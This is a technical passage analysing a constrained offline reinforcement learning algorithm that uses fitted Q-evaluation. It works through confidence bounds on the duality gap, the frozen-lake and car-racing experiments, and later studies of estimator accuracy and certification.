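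In the fast/safe example, the mixture with 12% fast has C = 0.552 and G = 0.08. With λ̂ = 1.6, its true gap is 0.032. Suppose every FQE estimate happens to equal the true value but has a standard error of 0.01. Certifying safety takes a single bound, 0.08 + 1.645 × 0.01 = 0.096, which is below the limit of 0.10. For the gap, the 5% error allowance is split equally between the upper and lower values. The table compares a class of two policies with a class as large as the frozen lake's, assuming the additional policies have the same standard error and no lower estimated Lagrangian.

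| 95% confidence bound | Two policies | 4⁶⁴ policies |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint cost, at most | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Upper value, at most | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lower value, at least | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Gap, at most | 0.14 | 0.43 |

The safety bound is the same in both columns, while the bound on the gap triples. In practice the difference would be larger, because FQE is much less accurate for policies that the log covers poorly.

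Dynamic programming offers a way to bound the lower value without counting policies. Suppose that a function Q satisfies

Q(x,a) ≤ c(x,a) + λ̂·g(x,a) + γ E[min_a′ Q(x′,a′)] + e

at every state and action. Then no policy has an expected combined cost below the average of min_a Q(x,a) over the starting states, minus e/(1 − γ). Subtracting λ̂·τ as well gives ℓ. FQI's final Q-function is a natural candidate, but the inequality has to hold everywhere, whereas regression controls only the average error over the log. At γ = 0.95, an e of 0.01 already lowers ℓ by 0.2. Where the log has no data, Q has to take the lowest possible cost, which can make ℓ very low.

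Even with full coverage, the minimum is hard to estimate when several policies tie for best, because chance errors then decide which one looks best and the estimate is no longer close to normal. Such ties are typical at a saddle point. For example, the fast and safe policies tie at 0.52. If their estimated Lagrangians have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the smaller of the two averages 0.509. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) addresses this problem by replacing the sharp optimum with a smooth approximation.

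Narrower claims about cost are easier to certify. An engineer could show that the mixture has a lower cost than the earlier controller, whose cost is a plain average over logged episodes. Bootstrapped FQE could also support the claim that no policy on a short list, fixed in advance, has a cost lower than the mixture's by more than a stated amount.

### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, instead certify a selection of logged episodes. They rank the episodes with a safety score learned from comparisons of short clips, keep those above a threshold, and train a policy to imitate them. A person labels 200 random episodes as over or under the cost budget. Over the random choice of these 200 episodes, the procedure has at most a 10% probability of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the episodes are unsafe.

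They need no correction for repeated tests because they test thresholds in a fixed order, each at the full 10% level, and stop at the first failure. A false certificate then requires the first bad threshold to pass its own test, which happens with probability at most 10%. The constrained loop instead continues after every failure until a check passes.

The certificate does not cover the cost of the resulting policy. On 15 simulated tasks, the procedure certified the selected episodes on four, while the policies met the budget on 12. On an uncertified swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even policies trained only on safe episodes exceeded the budget on three of 20 tasks.

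The 10% is the probability that the procedure issues a false certificate, not the share of issued certificates that are false. On Ant, a walking-robot task, the procedure certified a selection in under 1% of repeated draws, and every one of those certificates was false. The same applies to a held-out safety test. If the loop produces only unsafe mixtures, the test will reject most of them, but every mixture that passes is unsafe.

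Haroon and Fleming also certify the policies directly, using episodes collected by running them. On ten of the 15 tasks, an upper confidence bound on expected cost was within the budget in every training run. This method certifies the quantity the constraint limits, but it requires running the policy before anyone has shown it to be safe.

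## What the experiments show

Le and colleagues tested their algorithm on two simulated problems, a frozen lake and a car race, where they could run the finished policies and measure their actual costs.

| | Frozen lake | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| State | One of 64 squares (8 × 8) | Three frames of 96 × 96 colour pixels |
| Actions | 4 | 12 |
| Log | 5,000 episodes | About 1,500 episodes, 94,000 transitions |
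| Constraint costs | Falling into a hole | Braking; distance from the lane centre |
| Limits | 0.1, about 75% of the earlier controller's cost | About 75% of the costs of an unconstrained online learner |
| Cap B | 30 | 10 |
| Step size η | 50 | 0.01 |

### The frozen lake

The estimated gap fell quickly and steadily towards zero. In test runs the mixture always met the limit, and its objective cost converged to that of DQN, an online learner trained without the constraint. Both of the mixture's costs were also lower than the earlier controller's.

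The paper describes that controller in two different ways. In the main text, it follows the shortest path to the goal with some random suboptimal actions added. In the appendix, it takes a random action with probability 0.95 and otherwise follows a trained network. These two controllers would produce very different logs. If the random choices were uniform, the appendix's controller would take every action at least about 24% of the time in each state, but few of its episodes would avoid the holes and reach the goal. The main text's controller would cover the direct routes well and the rest of the lake poorly.

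The limit of 0.1 fits the main text better than the appendix. If 0.1 is about 75% of the controller's constraint cost, that cost was about 0.13, and a nearly random walk among the holes should fall in much more often. Heavy discounting could keep some late falls from adding much to the cost, or the appendix may have swapped its two percentages.

### Why the gap could fall so fast

For B = 30 and ω = 0.1, the convergence theorem requires a step size of about 0.0008 and a million rounds. The experiment used a step size of η = 50, about 60,000 times larger. At that step size, the theorem only bounds the gap by 3,000, which is uninformative because no gap on this lake can exceed 31. The experiment probably also ran for few rounds, since Le and colleagues' project page shows results labelled "iteration 1" and "iteration 5".

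A likely explanation for the fast convergence is that the best policy did not need the constraint. The only objective is to reach the goal, and falling into a hole ends the episode, so the objective already favours avoiding holes. The mixture matched the unconstrained optimum and met the limit, which is consistent with an optimal weight λ* of zero.

If FQI returned the same hole-free route in every round, the upper value would be that route's objective cost and the lower value would be that cost minus 0.1 × λ̂, so the gap would be 0.1 × λ̂. The weight starts at 15. With η = 50, it drops to 0.20 after one update and 0.001 after two, so the average weight after T rounds is about 15.2/T. The gap would then be 1.5 after one round, 0.30 after five and below 0.1 after 16. It would fall quickly and steadily, as the published gap does, but only because the starting weight is averaged over more rounds.

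With a constraint that affects the solution, the same step size can keep the gap from closing. In the fast/safe example, η = 50 makes the weight jump between 0.76 and 9.99, in a repeating cycle of one fast round and four safe ones. The mixture has the right share of fast, 20%, but the average weight settles near 7.0 instead of 1.6. The upper value is 0.52 and the lower value 0.25, so the gap stays at about 0.27 and a loop with ω = 0.1 would never stop.

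### The racing car

The car earns about 3.6 points for each new tile of a 281-tile track and loses 0.1 points per time step. One constraint limits the number of braking actions, and the other limits the car's cumulative distance from the centre of the lane. Le and colleagues collected the log from randomised driving by DDQN, an online learner.

The mixture exceeded the braking limit in the first several rounds. It then met both limits while its objective cost continued to improve, and it finished with an objective cost comparable to that of the unconstrained online learner. The individual policies in the mixture almost always met the limits too, so the mixture did not meet them merely by averaging a few dangerous policies with safe ones.

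The experiment also supports learning the weights automatically. In a grid search over fixed weights, only about 10% of the policies met both limits. None of the policies learned by least-squares policy iteration, a method with linear Q-functions, met both.

The car is a harder test of the weight update than the lake, but the paper plots the gap only for the lake. The theorem offers little help either. With B = 10, η = 0.01 and two constraints, its bound is 2,197/T + 0.2Ḡ². The first term takes about 22,000 rounds to fall to 0.1, and the second does not shrink with more rounds. The car results therefore show that the loop can find good policies from images, but not that the estimated gap indicates when it has found one.

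### FQE against other estimators in 2019 and 2020

Le and colleagues also tested FQE on its own. In each domain, they picked one policy and estimated its constraint cost using random subsets of 10% to 100% of the logged transitions, with 30 trials for each size. On the lake, FQE was about as accurate as two doubly robust estimators, and its estimate approached the true value as the subset grew. On the car, it was much more accurate than all the other estimators tested.

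The competing evaluation methods were at a disadvantage in the car experiment. The policy was deterministic and logged episodes lasted up to 469 steps, so per-decision importance sampling, which reweights each logged cost separately, typically gave an estimate of zero. This error is especially dangerous for a constraint cost, because every policy would pass. Replacing the policy with a randomised approximation still left large errors. The doubly robust methods needed a model of the environment, and the one Le and colleagues trained could not predict the car's state several steps ahead. A test on one policy also cannot determine ε_E, the largest error over all the policies that the loop evaluates.

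*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight environments, using 10,000 runs of each policy to find its true value. No estimator was best everywhere. FQE came within 10% of the best result in 23.7% of the conditions, more often than any other regression-based method, and did particularly well with little data. On Enduro, an Atari driving game with episodes of 1,000 steps, no regression-based method clearly beat a simple average of the logged returns.

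A large difference between policies can also reduce the accuracy of the estimates more than a long horizon does. In one comparison, longer episodes made the estimates 10 times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the new policy and the old controller made them 100 times less accurate. This matters for the constrained loop because FQI does nothing to keep its policies close to the old controller.

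Paine, Paduraru and colleagues studied this effect with 256 policies per task in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Two of their three learning algorithms encourage a policy to stay close to the logged actions, and FQE ranked the policies from these two well, with rank correlations above 0.9 on most tasks. The third, D4PG, maximises its own value estimates, much as FQI minimises its estimated cost. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, FQE ranked the D4PG policies poorly and substantially overestimated their rewards.

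In every task, FQE overestimated less than the learners' own Q-functions did. This supports the 2019 algorithm's choice to evaluate each policy separately instead of reusing FQI's estimate. But FQE's remaining error was largest for the kind of learner most like FQI, and overestimating a reward corresponds to underestimating a cost.

### Recent evidence

FQE is still widely used, and newer experiments show how much its accuracy depends on the log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a test with three logs of discount decisions: one from the incumbent policy, one from a single policy that randomised its actions, and one from a mixture of historical policies.

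| Log | Rank correlation of FQE with the truth | Best policy's visits to states that the log barely reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent policy | −0.33 | 90% |
| One randomised policy | −0.04 | 75% |
| Mixture of historical policies | 0.70 | 0% |

The randomised log contained every action, but rarely in the states that the best policy reaches. FQE underestimated that policy's reward by 0.23 on this log and by 0.03 on the mixture. The candidates' true values differed by at most 0.34, so an error of 0.23 was large enough to rank them in the wrong order.

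With a suitable target policy, FQE can be much more accurate than importance sampling. *Intra-Option Fitted Q-Evaluation* (Deng and Hanna, 2026) evaluated policies that commit to a skill, such as walking towards a waypoint, for several steps. Ordinary FQE cannot represent this commitment, so it instead evaluated a policy that redraws its skill at every step. On three maze tasks with data from a skill-based controller, FQE's mean squared error was 0.23 to 1.96 for the redrawing policy and 1.07 to 14.85 for the committed policy. Importance sampling had errors of 6.35 to 79.2 for the committed policy, even with access to skill labels.

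More data did not remove FQE's error for the committed policy. The constrained loop avoids this error by evaluating each policy in its mixture separately.

Medical studies usually cannot run a policy to check its value. In *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), which studies life support for children, plain FQI produced policies with high FQE values, but these policies also disagreed most with the clinicians' logged decisions. The estimates were therefore most favourable where the logged data supported them least. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) guards against this by first keeping the 10% of policies whose actions best match the data, then choosing the one with the highest FQE value.

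*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment in a registry of 129,000 patients, found that learners' own Q-functions gave estimates 5 to 131 times larger than FQE did. FQE estimated a small improvement of 0.0069, with a 95% confidence interval that just excluded zero. The study nevertheless attributes the apparent benefit to confounding, which arises when doctors base their decisions on information that the data do not contain. A confidence interval computed from the same data does not account for this error.

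FQE can also overestimate costs. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that switches between a reward-seeking policy and a cautious one, depending on their estimated costs. When the method used FQE to estimate both rewards and costs, the cost estimates often exceeded the limit, so the method chose the action with the lowest estimated cost and earned little reward. Since the direction of the error varies between problems, no standard correction would work for all of them.

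### Why a correct ranking is not enough

*DT²* (2026), which uses FQE to compare policies, notes that rankings can be correct even when the values are biased. Correct rankings are enough to choose the best policy from a list. But a constraint test compares a policy's estimated value with a fixed threshold, so an error that affects every policy equally can change the result.

Suppose FQE underestimates every constraint cost in the fast/safe example by 0.04. Fast then appears to have G = 0.26 instead of 0.30, and safe 0.01 instead of 0.05. FQE still ranks the two policies correctly, but the loop settles on a mixture with 36% fast, whose estimated constraint cost is 0.10 and true cost is 0.14. The estimated gap approaches zero, while the true gap is 0.34. The effect is the same as raising the limit by 0.04. If FQE instead overestimates every constraint cost by 0.04, the loop returns a mixture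 with only 4% fast. This mixture meets the constraint, but its objective cost is 0.584 instead of 0.52.

The objective is less sensitive to this kind of error because the gap contains the difference Ĉ(π̂) − Ĉ(π̃), so an equal error in both terms cancels. For the constraints, the level of the estimate matters as well as the differences between policies. A rank correlation of 0.9 may be good evidence that FQE can help choose between policies, but it does not show that any of them meets a constraint limit.

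Some value estimates that are consistently too high or too low may be correctable. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusts a finished value estimate to agree better with one-step Bellman targets. In a test on a simulated hopping robot with deliberately undertrained neural FQE, even a linear adjustment greatly reduced the error of the Q-function. An increasing linear adjustment preserves the order of the estimates, so its benefit comes from correcting their level and scale. The test does not show how much a fully trained estimate would improve.

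### Reruns by other researchers

Polosky, da Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Offline Policy Optimization*, compared the 2019 algorithm with their own method, COPO. Their first test used a 5 × 5 grid. Entering the leftmost or rightmost column incurred a cost, and walking anticlockwise earned a reward, which was highest on the outer edge. The log held 1,000 episodes of random movement. They ran both algorithms 100 times for each of five limits on the average cost per step, from 0.4 to 0.8.

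Both algorithms kept their average cost within all five limits. The 2019 algorithm earned a lower reward at every limit, averaging 0.821 per step against 0.897 for COPO, and its costs varied more at four of the five. Polosky and colleagues report this spread as twice the standard error, a figure that averages 0.0375 for the 2019 algorithm. If that is the standard error over the 100 runs, the costs of individual runs had a standard deviation of about 0.19. Many runs could then have exceeded the limit even though the average met it, which matters to an engineer who has one log and so gets only one run.

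The second test used a two-legged walking robot with a speed limit. The 2019 algorithm ended with a cost 10.4% higher than COPO's at a similar reward. But the robot's actions are continuous and FQI needs a finite set, so Polosky and colleagues replaced FQI with another learner, AlgaeDICE. The result is therefore weak evidence about the original combination of FQI and FQE.

Newer benchmark comparisons often omit the 2019 algorithm. Chemingui and colleagues, for example, tested eight earlier offline methods, but not this one, on eight simulated robot tasks with a strict cost limit. Those methods exceeded the limit in 38 of the 64 method-task combinations. BEAR-Lag, which like the 2019 algorithm penalises costs with a Lagrangian, exceeded it on seven tasks, with costs between 7 and 30 times the limit. Chemingui and colleagues' own method met the limit on all eight. The results show how hard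 it is to meet a strict limit using logged data, but the experiments did not test FQE or the gap.

### Estimated gap against true gap

No published work appears to compare the estimated gap with the true gap. The frozen-lake plot shows the estimated gap next to a line at zero, which marks the ideal value rather than the measured true gap. Polosky and colleagues report costs and rewards, and the studies of FQE measure its error for individual policies.

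The lake results allow a rough check. The mixture met its limit in test runs, so its true upper value was its objective cost. Constraint costs are never negative, so the lower value is at least the unconstrained optimum minus 0.1 × λ̂, where λ̂ is the average weight. If DQN found that optimum, the mixture's objective cost was close to it and the true gap was at most about 0.1 × λ̂. This bound is small once λ̂ is small, so the estimated gap was probably right at the end of this run.

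With only 64 squares and known transition probabilities, a program could easily compute C and G exactly for every policy in the mixture, find the true best response by dynamic programming, and plot the estimated and true gaps in every round. This test would be most informative with a constraint that affects the optimal policy and with some dangerous moves removed from the log, since the two gaps should differ most under those conditions.
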